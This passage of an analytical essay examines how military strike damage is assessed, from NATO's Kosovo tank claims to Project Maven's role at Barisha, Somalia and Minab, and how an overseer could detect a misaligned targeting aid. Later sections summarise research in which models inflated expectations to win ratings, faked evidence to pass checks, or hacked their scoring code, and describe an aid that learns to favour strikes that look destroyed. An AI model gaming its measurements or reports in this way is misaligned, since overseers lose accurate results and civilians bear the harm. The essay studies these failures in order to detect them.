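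| Date | Who gave the figure | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1999 | US defence secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| 16 June 1999 | Serbian army commander | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| By July 1999 | General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander | 110 | 210 | 449 |
| September 1999 | NATO's review | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| May 2000 | Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |

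*Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) reports an even higher claim from the last days of the war, when American military leaders said aircraft had destroyed half of the 300 tanks in Kosovo. Doubts grew when the Serbian army withdrew. *Liberation Of Kosovo* (Fisk, 1999) reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone. If there had been 300 tanks, at most 50 were lost. But Clark later estimated that there had been 350, which would allow for up to 100 losses, and Fisk noted that more soldiers left than NATO had thought were there. As with Iraq's launchers, nobody could work out the losses by subtraction without a reliable count from before the war.

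Clark ordered a review, and a team of 35 visited the bombed sites in July. A staff of 200 then compared the pilots' reports with photographs, cockpit video and other intelligence. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives the outcome for 181 reported strikes on tanks. Investigators found 26 wrecks on the ground and accepted another 67 hits on other evidence. They attributed 19 reports to double counting and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. CBS News (1999) also attributed the lower totals to repeat counts and decoys.

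NATO's figure of 93 is the number of tanks its aircraft hit. Haun classes the 26 wrecks as catastrophic losses and the other 67 as severely damaged, so by NATO's own figures fewer than a third of those tanks were beyond recovery.

Newsweek's much lower figure came from a draft by the team that had visited the sites. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* reported it as the number of tanks "verifiably destroyed", and to that extent it was fair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. The draft listed what remained in Kosovo in July, so it could not include any tank the Serbs had taken home.

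The Serbian figure of 13 lost tanks is close to the 14 wrecks, perhaps because the army counted only tanks that it had to abandon. But General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who gave the figure, is an unreliable source. He also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, and the team on the ground found three times as many wrecked personnel carriers as he admitted losing.

The two sides debated the evidence in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). John Barry, who had co-written the Newsweek article, pointed out that the team visited nearly every site where a pilot had claimed a kill and found few wrecks, no debris in the craters, and no marks from towing. He also criticized the other evidence. For 55% of the strikes that NATO accepted, only one source supported the pilot's report, and in just over four in ten of those cases that source was a flash seen by a satellite. A flash confirms that a bomb went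 off but usually not what it hit. By Barry's figures, a flash was the only support for the pilot's report in more than a fifth of all accepted strikes.

Stephen Aubin, who had defended NATO's figures in the magazine, replied that the team reached the sites one to three months after the strikes. Armies routinely clear away damaged vehicles, and NATO had video of Serbian transporters carrying them off under tarpaulins. He wrote that where NATO had relied on a single extra source, that source was strong enough to remove all doubt. He did not answer the point about the flashes.

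NATO's review leader and Barry even disagreed about whether there were tow marks. The review leader had said that they were clearly visible, while Barry quoted the team as finding none. *True Blue*, by Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on the campaign, adds that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters in their withdrawal. Barry insisted that the Serb army had no heavy lifting gear in Kosovo.

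Removal would explain the missing hulls, but it would not explain the clean craters well. The evidence best supports at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed and perhaps as many as 93 hit. Even the upper figure is lower than every claim NATO and the Pentagon made during the summer.

### What NATO's review could miss about decoys

Serbian forces built decoys from cheap materials. The Independent described a false bridge made of polythene sheeting, 300 metres from the real one, which NATO "destroyed" many times. It also described false tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, which took many more hits than the real ones. Thomas cites a press report that 3,000 precision weapons hit decoys 500 times and destroyed only 50 tanks.

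NATO's review, by contrast, found just 25 decoys among its 1,102 confirmed strikes. Comparing the two figures calls for caution, because they cover different sets of strikes and the review could count only the decoys that somebody recognised. A decoy that fooled both the pilot and the analyst would be among the confirmed hits.

Some of the deception depended on timing. Serbian officers had learned from earlier campaigns when satellites and reconnaissance aircraft would pass over. According to Thomas, they put real vehicles where NATO would see them, then moved them and left substitutes, in some cases an old tractor with a telephone pole for a gun. A decision aid facing the same trick could label a tank correctly and still send a bomb to the tractor that later replaced it. Someone would have to look again just before the strike, preferably with a different kind of sensor, because improving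 the original label would not reveal the swap.

Clark's first and second estimates differed by 17 tanks and 57 personnel carriers. Thomas equates this to almost two reinforced infantry battalions that an invading army's ground commanders would not have expected to meet.

Phil Haun, who wrote *Attacking Fielded Forces*, flew A-10s over Kosovo. In 2010 he went back to check his own reports, visiting six of the places he had bombed and asking villagers what they remembered. They confirmed his reports where he had seen the target himself. At one site they said that the Serbs or NATO peacekeepers had towed away some of the damaged vehicles, which gives NATO's explanation some independent support. Haun concluded that, of all the equipment he hit, the Serbs had abandoned only what he hit in the final days.

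The exception was a long metal building near the village of Viti. Haun had noticed muddy tracks leading to it from freshly dug earthworks and inferred that tanks were inside. A day earlier, other pilots had attacked a building after a drone showed 20 military vehicles going in, and they had seen pale yellowish-green smoke. Haun's building gave off the same smoke when it burned. The villagers did not back up his inference, so the smoke, which had seemed to confirm the earlier strike, was no evidence that this one had hit tanks.

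Six sites are too few to estimate an error rate, and Haun chose them partly because they were near main roads. But an overseer can still use his distinction with little extra work, by recording whether anyone saw each target or only inferred it, and keeping a separate success rate for each group.

Haun also objects to the whole argument about tanks. If the Serbs hid their armour because they feared air attack, a low count of wrecks might mean that the bombing was working. But they kept expelling civilians, driving from village to village in stolen cars that NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking. An accurate count of wrecked tanks would have shown how well NATO was hitting tanks, but not whether it was stopping the expulsions.

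### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

Ukraine used a similar trick against Russia in 2022. The United States had supplied it with HIMARS, truck-mounted rocket launchers that Russia badly wanted to destroy, and Ukrainian workshops built wooden copies. Russian drone operators found the copies hard to tell from real launchers and passed on their positions, and ships in the Black Sea fired cruise missiles at them. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in August that the copies had drawn at least ten of these missiles in a few weeks.

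An American official told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. In Iraq, the planners' low estimate had weakened this kind of comparison, but the United States knew exactly how many launchers it had supplied and could tell that the Russian total was impossible. Russian officers had to estimate the number, so they could not have been so sure. An overseer assessing strikes on an enemy's equipment will usually have to estimate it too.

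### Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025

A strike can also hit a genuine target and still fail to achieve its purpose. On 22 June 2025 American bombs and missiles struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Satellite photographs showed holes in the mountain above Fordow and ruined buildings at Isfahan, so nobody seriously disputed the physical damage. People disagreed about the functional damage, much of which was in halls too deep underground for satellites to photograph.

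President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment facilities. Within three days, journalists had learned that the Defense Intelligence Agency, in a first assessment, had estimated with low confidence that Iran's programme was delayed by only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe then said that several key facilities were destroyed and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. On 2 July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

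Part of this disagreement came from people answering different questions. Trump and Ratcliffe were talking about particular facilities, while the first assessment estimated the length of the delay. That length also depended on what Iran had kept elsewhere, such as spare centrifuges and enriched uranium. Grossi's inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Ratcliffe and the first assessment could therefore both have been right.

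Inspectors could have settled much of this on site, but Iran suspended its cooperation with them early in July. That left both sides in the American debate to interpret mostly the same kinds of evidence, such as satellite images and intercepted messages. Agreement between two agencies would have been weak evidence, because Iran could have misled both by hiding equipment or by exaggerating the damage in conversations it expected others to overhear.

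### Iran's missiles in 2026

The war that began in February 2026 raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Trump's administration claimed severe damage to Iran's forces. In November, Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* (2026) reported that the latest intelligence appeared to contradict those claims.

Israel's more specific count listed about 330 of Iran's 470 missile launchers, or 70%, as destroyed or blocked in. A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance may be undamaged, and Iran can use it again as soon as somebody clears the rubble. Because the count combined destroyed and blocked launchers, outsiders could not tell how many Iran had lost for good.

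Iran later reopened 30 of 33 missile sites. An analyst who reported a blocked entrance in March could have been right, but it would be a mistake to assume that the entrance was still blocked months later. To tell whether the report was wrong or the entrance had since been reopened, an overseer needs a dated picture from just after the strike, showing whether the entrance was closed, and later dated pictures showing when it opened.

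In June, the South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) reported intelligence assessments that Iran had also restocked during an eight-week truce, probably with some Russian-made weapons. These new deliveries can't be used to check whether the wartime estimates were right.

By October, Western intelligence believed that Iran had preserved key weapons factories through the attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*. If officials had counted any of those factories as destroyed in their first estimates, they were wrong. Even so, Lamson (2026) argued that month in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* that Iran would find it very hard to restore its output.

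Two estimates of the stockpile followed in November. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* reported that Iran probably had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles left and could build about 50 a month. Days later, American officials told The Wall Street Journal that the total was between 1,500 and 2,500. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* adds that even the lower number is more than half of the estimated prewar stockpile.

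If Iran had built 50 missiles a month from the end of the main campaign in early April, about 350 of the missiles in that stockpile would have been new by mid-November. The other 1,150 to 2,150 would have either survived the war or come from abroad. Iran probably built fewer in the first months, when its factories were in the worst condition, so the number that survived or were imported is probably larger. Unless foreign suppliers sent many hundreds, most of the missiles Iran had in November had survived the bombing.

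This makes any claim that the strikes destroyed most of Iran's missiles hard to believe, but it does not refute Israel's count, which was of launchers. Iran could have 2,000 missiles and only 140 working launchers, which would let it keep firing for a long time but limit how many missiles it could fire at once. People who compare a wartime figure for launchers with a November figure for missiles may wrongly conclude that Israel exaggerated.

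No published source shows that AI caused anyone to overestimate the damage in Iran. Maven helped find and rank targets in this war, but nothing public connects its output to the claims officials made afterwards. Human analysts looking at closed tunnels would have faced the same uncertainty without Maven.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported that the officials who gave the November range called it a low-confidence assessment because they found it hard to track how many missiles Iran had in storage or ready to launch. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's forces, told The Wall Street Journal that such work "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". He added that Iran's forces were already hard to estimate before the war, so the starting figure is uncertain too.

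If 1,500 is more than half of the pre-war stockpile, that stockpile was smaller than 3,000. After everything Iran had fired, lost, built and bought, its stockpile might therefore have shrunk by almost half at the bottom of the range, or by less than a sixth at the top. The range is 1,000 missiles wide, or 20 months of production at the estimated rate, so two such estimates made half a year apart could not reliably show whether Iran was rebuilding.

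US leaders have to make decisions with these numbers anyway. Officials said that Iran's recovery had affected Trump's thinking about further strikes, and *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen, 2026) describes the remaining missiles as a challenge to his plans. If new strikes follow, planners will choose targets from a record that may still show a reopened tunnel as closed.

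## Finding which results nobody collects, and what an aid learns without them

Somebody was at least trying to measure the results in the disputes over NATO's tanks and Iran's launchers. Many other results of a strike have no analyst assigned to them. Damage analysts study the target, so they may learn nothing about who else was in the building. They do not write reports on targets that nobody struck, and they can seldom say whether one strike brought the end of the war closer. An overseer who judges an aid by the available reports will miss all of this, and software tuned on those reports won't account for it either.

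### Listing the missing results

An overseer can look for these gaps before the first strike by starting from what the users want and fear, instead of from the boxes on a damage form. For each kind of recommendation, the overseer lists what could follow from accepting or rejecting it. Beside each result, the overseer writes what evidence would reveal it and who must collect that evidence. The list for the truck beside the shed might look like this.

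| Possible result | Evidence that would reveal it | Who looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is wrecked | Drone and satellite pictures | Damage analysts |
| The truck was a crane | Inspection of the wreck | Nobody, unless troops reach it |
| A family was sheltering in the shed | Relatives, hospitals, local reporters | Outside monitors, or the military after a complaint |
| A launcher that the aid passed over fires a week later | Radar tracks traced back to the launch point | Missile-warning staff, who may never tell the aid's overseer |
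| The enemy fights on as before | Months of events | Political leaders, who cannot trace it to one strike |

Only the results in the first row are reliably reported, and outsiders usually have to collect those in the third. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, writes that warring parties rarely track the effects of their own actions and do it poorly when they try. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes one exception, an official report, public since August, on two attacks in Yemen the year before. But a strike that kills one passer-by is much easier to miss than attacks that kill so many people.

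The last row has mattered a lot in the Iran war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. An aid could have a perfect record against every target on such a list without stopping these attacks. That failure is not necessarily the aid's fault, since commanders asked it for targets and chose the strategy themselves.

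### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that while most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound, Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost an arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press.

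The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results, so the public still has no agreed account of who was in the vehicle.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, but the detection did not show whether the men inside were a threat. Developers who score a detector only on whether the vehicles it marks are vehicles would count Barisha as a success, and even as a case where software outperformed people. A person ordered the attack, and nothing published suggests that Maven was misaligned. The case shows how a correct label can lead to a result that the label's score doesn't measure.

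Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Until then, for more than six years, outsiders looking into the deaths had no particular reason to ask about software.

Even when the military accepts that it killed a civilian, it may be unable to tell whether the aid was involved. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The military later admitted one civilian casualty. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the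 strike that killed him was one of those the technology officer had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the list of confirmed deaths how many followed from an aid's advice. This gap looks fairly easy to close. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Project Maven, already puts a standard notice on intelligence that AI has produced. If staff kept a similar notice attached to each target, from the first detection to any later inquiry into harm, they could at least connect deaths to the aid's advice.

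### Somalia before and after Maven

Without that connection, the next best method is to compare periods. According to Manson, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The Intercept published this analysis on 18 November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

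| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If the death toll per strike had stayed at its earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Chance alone could explain the change in the last row, because it reflects only about nine strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second.

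As Shabibi points out, the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the government was also changing the rules. It declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used private contractors more.

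The dates make these explanations hard to separate. Informed Comment (2018) puts the first reports of the looser rules in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the looser rules cover part of the period before Maven and all of the period after it. The War Horse adds that the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times the previous year's number. Maven reached Somalia only in the last weeks of that year, so strikes were already increasing before it could have had any effect, although it may have increased them further.

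A fairer test of the same data would compare April to December 2017 with the months that followed, since the looser rules applied throughout. Yemen might also serve as a comparison if Maven arrived there later or never, because parts of it lost the stricter rules at about the same time. Neither test would be as good as one based on the list of strikes in which staff used Maven, but that list is classified. Bot Mutiny quotes the article's admission that measuring AI's role across enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

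The count of deaths may also have become more complete. Amnesty International and several journalists were investigating Somalia by 2019, and people who look harder for deaths usually find more of them. Official figures can't show whether this happened, because for years the military barely produced any. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child, and its spokesman called this the command's first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). There is no public information on whether Maven played any part in that strike.

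Amnesty's Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that, as far as the group could tell, the command did not investigate on the ground. None of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had ever spoken to an official about the strikes. By February 2020, Airwars had listed 61 incidents of alleged civilian harm since 2007, of which 31 were confirmed by the command or supported by at least two credible sources (The Intercept, 2020).

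Shabibi's more cautious conclusion still holds. There is no public evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate there. Palantir's spokesperson called its technology critical to protecting civilians, and the Somali figures neither support nor refute that. Manson reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, though they may have done better in Somalia because developers had trained them on drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. An armed force that tries out an aid in such a place will probably learn little about its mistakes, because few people are in a position to report them.

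### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). By 11 March, an early Pentagon finding had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error" (Turse, *Pentagon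 Report*, 2026).

The number of dead is less certain. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156, Livingstone at least 168 and Turse at least 175. This is probably the most closely examined strike of the war, and the published tolls still differ by 19.

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Their account is detailed and plausible, but outsiders can't check it against the review. As EconoTimes relays it, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, and after staff cuts no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site.

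In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) relays more of Bloomberg's findings. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the review is unpublished and Bloomberg's sources described AI as one cause among several.

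Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Palantir may be right that Maven did what it was built to do, but the staff seem to have relied on a check that the company did not think it was providing. An overseer could have found this out in advance by asking the staff and Palantir who was supposed to notice an old database entry.

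The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that it had opened the inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, had asked for a publication date by 26 October. According to Erfan, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The lag therefore depends on who the overseer is, since it was a few hours for those officials but has been nine months so far for Congress and the public.

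If the reported causes are right, Maven was mistaken at Minab, not misaligned, because commanders wanted IRGC sites and it recommended a site that the database wrongly listed as one. The ordinary damage report would not have exposed the error, because an analyst who was asked whether the missiles had destroyed the listed facility could have looked at the ruins and answered yes. People learned the truth because more than 150 people had died and their families and local officials spoke out. If another old entry had sent a missile into a disused warehouse, nobody would have had much reason to check the entry, so we can infer very little from Minab about how many others were wrong.

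Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

### What happens at the sites an aid rejects

A better aid would have left the school at Minab off its list. No report would have recorded that decision, because there would have been no strike to assess. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes exist only for the options that somebody chose, so a record of outcomes contains no direct information about the rest. This problem differs from the bias described earlier, in which analysts checked only the strikes that a camera could see, because it would remain even if inspectors visited every strike site.

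In this invented example, an aid considers 1,000 suspicious sites and recommends striking 200. Forces strike all 200, and inspectors later confirm that 160 held missile launchers, so four out of five recommendations were right. The overseer also needs to know how many launchers were at the 800 rejected sites.

| | If few rejected sites held launchers | If many did |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers at the 200 struck sites | 160 | 160 |
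| Launchers at the 800 rejected sites | 40 | 480 |
| Share of all launchers that the aid found | 80% | 25% |

The aid's record is the same in both columns. Without information from the rejected sites, the overseer knows only that the aid found between 17% and 100% of the launchers. Inspecting the 200 craters more carefully would not narrow that range.

A bank with this problem can lend to a few applicants whom its software turned down and see whether they repay. A commander may not bomb rejected sites to find out what was there, but analysts can watch some of them. Suppose they choose 50 of the 800 at random, observe them for a month and see launchers at three. The best estimate is then 48 launchers among all the rejected sites, with a likely range of about 10 to 130. That would mean the aid found between roughly 55% and 94% of the launchers, which is still a wide range but much narrower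 than before. The true share could be lower, because a site where analysts saw nothing may hold a launcher that never moved.

The analysts must choose the sites at random, or at least without using the aid's scores. If they watch only the rejected sites that the aid ranked just below its cut-off, they will learn nothing about the sites it ranked much lower. To avoid a shared-source error, they also need some evidence from outside the feed that led the aid to reject the site.

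Selective labels can also prevent an aid from correcting itself. The mistaken aid described earlier gave tunnel entrances a score of zero because its database listed the tunnels as abandoned. Forces following its advice never strike a tunnel entrance, so no damage report contradicts the database. Developers can retrain the aid every week on thousands of new strikes against trucks, and it will still give tunnel entrances a score of zero.

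### How training on damage reports can change what an aid pursues

Developers have good reason to train on damage reports, which are plentiful and arrive soon after the strikes. They would take past strikes, mark each one 1 if the report read "destroyed" and 0 if it did not, and fit a model that predicts the mark from the type of target, its surroundings and the weapon. The aid would rank new targets by the predicted mark. Commanders would strike the top-ranked targets, analysts would write new reports, and the developers would add those to the data and refit the model. The model would never receive the real results, so it could learn about them only to the extent that the reports reflect them.

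Let *g* be the chance that a strike on a certain kind of target really achieves its purpose. Let *s* be the chance that analysts report such a success as a success, and *f* the chance that they report a failure as a success. The chance of a good report is then

*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

If *s* and *f* are the same for every kind of target, and *s* is larger than *f*, then ranking targets by the chance of a good report gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of a good result, even if the reports are quite inaccurate. The ranking can go wrong when *s* and *f* vary between kinds of target, as in these invented figures.

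| | Isolated bunker | Building in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Strike really achieves its purpose (*g*) | 70% | 40% |
| Success reported as success (*s*) | 60% | 95% |
| Failure reported as success (*f*) | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of a good report | 45% | 80% |

Analysts struggle to confirm damage inside a bunker, so many real successes go unreported. They readily report a collapsed building as destroyed, whatever was inside it. An aid trained on these reports therefore ranks buildings above bunkers. If commanders move 100 strikes from bunkers to buildings on its advice, reported successes rise from about 45 to 80 while real successes fall from 70 to 40.

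More data will not correct this, because a strike on a building really does have an 80% chance of a good report. The formula leaves out civilians unless developers make their safety part of a strike's purpose and somebody records civilian deaths. The trained aid is misaligned, even without any intent to deceive.

Late corrections add to the problem. If reliable corrections take three weeks and developers retrain every week, the newest three weeks of data are always first reports. Developers who give recent strikes more weight because the enemy keeps changing its methods also give more weight to the least reliable labels.

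So far the aid has only chosen among targets. An aid that also recommends the weapon and the hour of attack can affect what the cameras record. A bigger bomb leaves more convincing damage, and a strike just before bad weather may leave the first report uncorrected. Training that rewards favourable reports will encourage these choices whenever they produce more such reports. An aid that drafts the damage report has the most direct influence, since changing the wording could improve its score without changing the strike.

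### Experiments on early ratings and false measurements

Researchers have studied milder versions of this loop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise people shopping online, choosing restaurants or picking courses. In one version, evaluators rated the advice before they knew its consequences. The models learned to raise people's expectations, so customers were more satisfied with the advice but did worse by following it. In the other version, evaluators first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. Models trained on these ratings gave substantially better advice.

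The first half of this result carries over to targeting fairly well. An officer who rates a recommendation as soon as it appears, or after a first report, is also judging its prospects rather than its result, so training on those ratings likewise rewards the aid for making prospects look good. The remedy is harder to transfer. In a simulated shop, the experimenters decide what each product can do, so they can always supply the outcome. To simulate a strike on the Minab site, they would have needed to know what was in the building. A simulation that relied on the military database would have shown the destruction of an IRGC facility, and evaluators would have rated the recommendation highly.

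According to the paper's theory, hindsight can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. This is plausible for exaggeration, because an adviser gains nothing by raising hopes if the evaluator sees the disappointing outcome before giving a rating. Simulated hindsight does not help when the AI's model is wrong.

A further difficulty is that an aid may influence several pieces of evidence at once. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They define measurement tampering as a system subverting multiple measurements so that a good outcome seems to have occurred when it has not. In their example, a model that is rewarded when its software passes tests may force the tests to pass instead of making the program work.

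They built four sets of examples. The simplest consists of short computer programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A "robber" and a "protector" then act on the vault, and three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness. The protector has altered the vault so that the shine and name checks also pass, and all three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is still there.

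In another set of stories, an AI must earn a certain profit, and an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and goes through the transactions. In some of them, the AI fakes the evidence instead of earning the money. Fakes made up 13% of the training stories and real successes 16%, so close to half of the stories that passed every check were fakes. A fourth check of a similar kind might not help much, because the AI could plan for that too.

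The researchers trained detection methods on two kinds of data: a trusted set of easy cases, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and a larger set in which some measurements were false but not labeled as such. They scored each method on how often it rated a real success above a fake one. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible score.

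In these datasets, as in targeting, an overseer sees several favourable signs and must decide whether a good result produced them. However, Roger and colleagues wrote the false cases into the data or had a language model write them, rather than training an AI until it tampered. Later, in June 2025, the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models including OpenAI's o3 had themselves exploited the code that scored them, in one case by interfering with the measurement of their program's speed. In those programming tasks, the models had access to the scoring code. A targeting aid could do something comparable only if it had some influence over the sensors, the timing or the report.

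The trusted set would be the hardest part to reproduce in a war, because it needs cases where people know the real result and are sure that the measurements match it. An armed force could get such cases from test ranges, or from captured ground that inspectors have searched, but those are unlikely to resemble a town under enemy control. A method that learned from these cases to separate real successes from false ones might fail in Minab. Enemy decoys would make real and false successes even harder to tell apart, because they can raise an aid's score without any tampering by the aid.

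No public evidence shows that anyone has trained Maven or a similar aid on damage reports. An overseer can ask the supplier which outcomes it used as training labels, who wrote them, and how long after each strike it collected them. If the labels came from first reports by analysts watching the aid's own video feed, the aid may have learned to recommend targets that look destroyed on that feed after a strike.

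## Calculating how long a misaligned aid could go unnoticed

An aid that has learned to recommend whatever looks destroyed will have a good early record. Its overseer can catch it only with results that somebody has checked against ground truth, and those results build up slowly and arrive late. A short formula gives a rough idea of the wait:

days to detection = *n* / (*r* × *v*) + *L*

In this formula, *n* is the number of checked results the overseer needs, *r* is the number of decisions a day, *v* is the verification rate, and *L* is the lag in days. The first term is the time forces take to carry out enough strikes to produce *n* checked results. The second is the wait for the last of those results.

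An error here is a recommendation that commanders would have rejected if they had known what it would lead to. Detection occurs when the overseer has good grounds to say that the aid makes too many errors. The overseer may still not know whether the aid is mistaken or misaligned, since either can produce the same record.

### How many checked results are enough

Suppose commanders will accept an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, and a bad aid is wrong 10% of the time. In 20 checked results, the acceptable aid makes one error on average and the bad one makes two, so the bad aid could easily make fewer errors by chance. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, shows how to calculate how many results are needed to tell the two aids apart.

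The overseer first chooses two risks. Here, an acceptable aid should set off a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, and the overseer should catch a bad aid 80% of the time. The normal curve turns these choices into the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842, and the number needed is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05)² ≈ 150

Each square root measures how much the results vary by chance at that error rate, and the denominator, 0.05, is the gap between the two rates. Because the formula squares the quotient, small gaps take many more results to detect. If the misaligned aid were wrong 7.5% of the time instead of 10%, the overseer would need about 540 results.

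The overseer would raise the alarm on finding 13 or more errors in 150 results. An acceptable aid makes seven or eight errors on average and reaches 13 by chance about 4% of the time. A bad aid makes 15 on average and reaches 13 about 75% of the time. This is slightly below the planned 80% because the formula allows fractions of an error, while real errors come in whole numbers. A correction that NIST recommends adds 20 results and restores the planned 80%, but the other inputs to the detection time are so uncertain that 150 results are enough.

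The figure is optimistic in other ways. It holds only if the overseer knows that 5% is the right standard, and nobody has published an error rate for targeting with or without Maven. An overseer who had to measure both rates would need about 340 checked results for each. The results must also be independent. If 30 of the 150 strikes came from the same outdated list, they might all be wrong for the same reason, and the overseer would learn much less from them than from 30 unrelated strikes.

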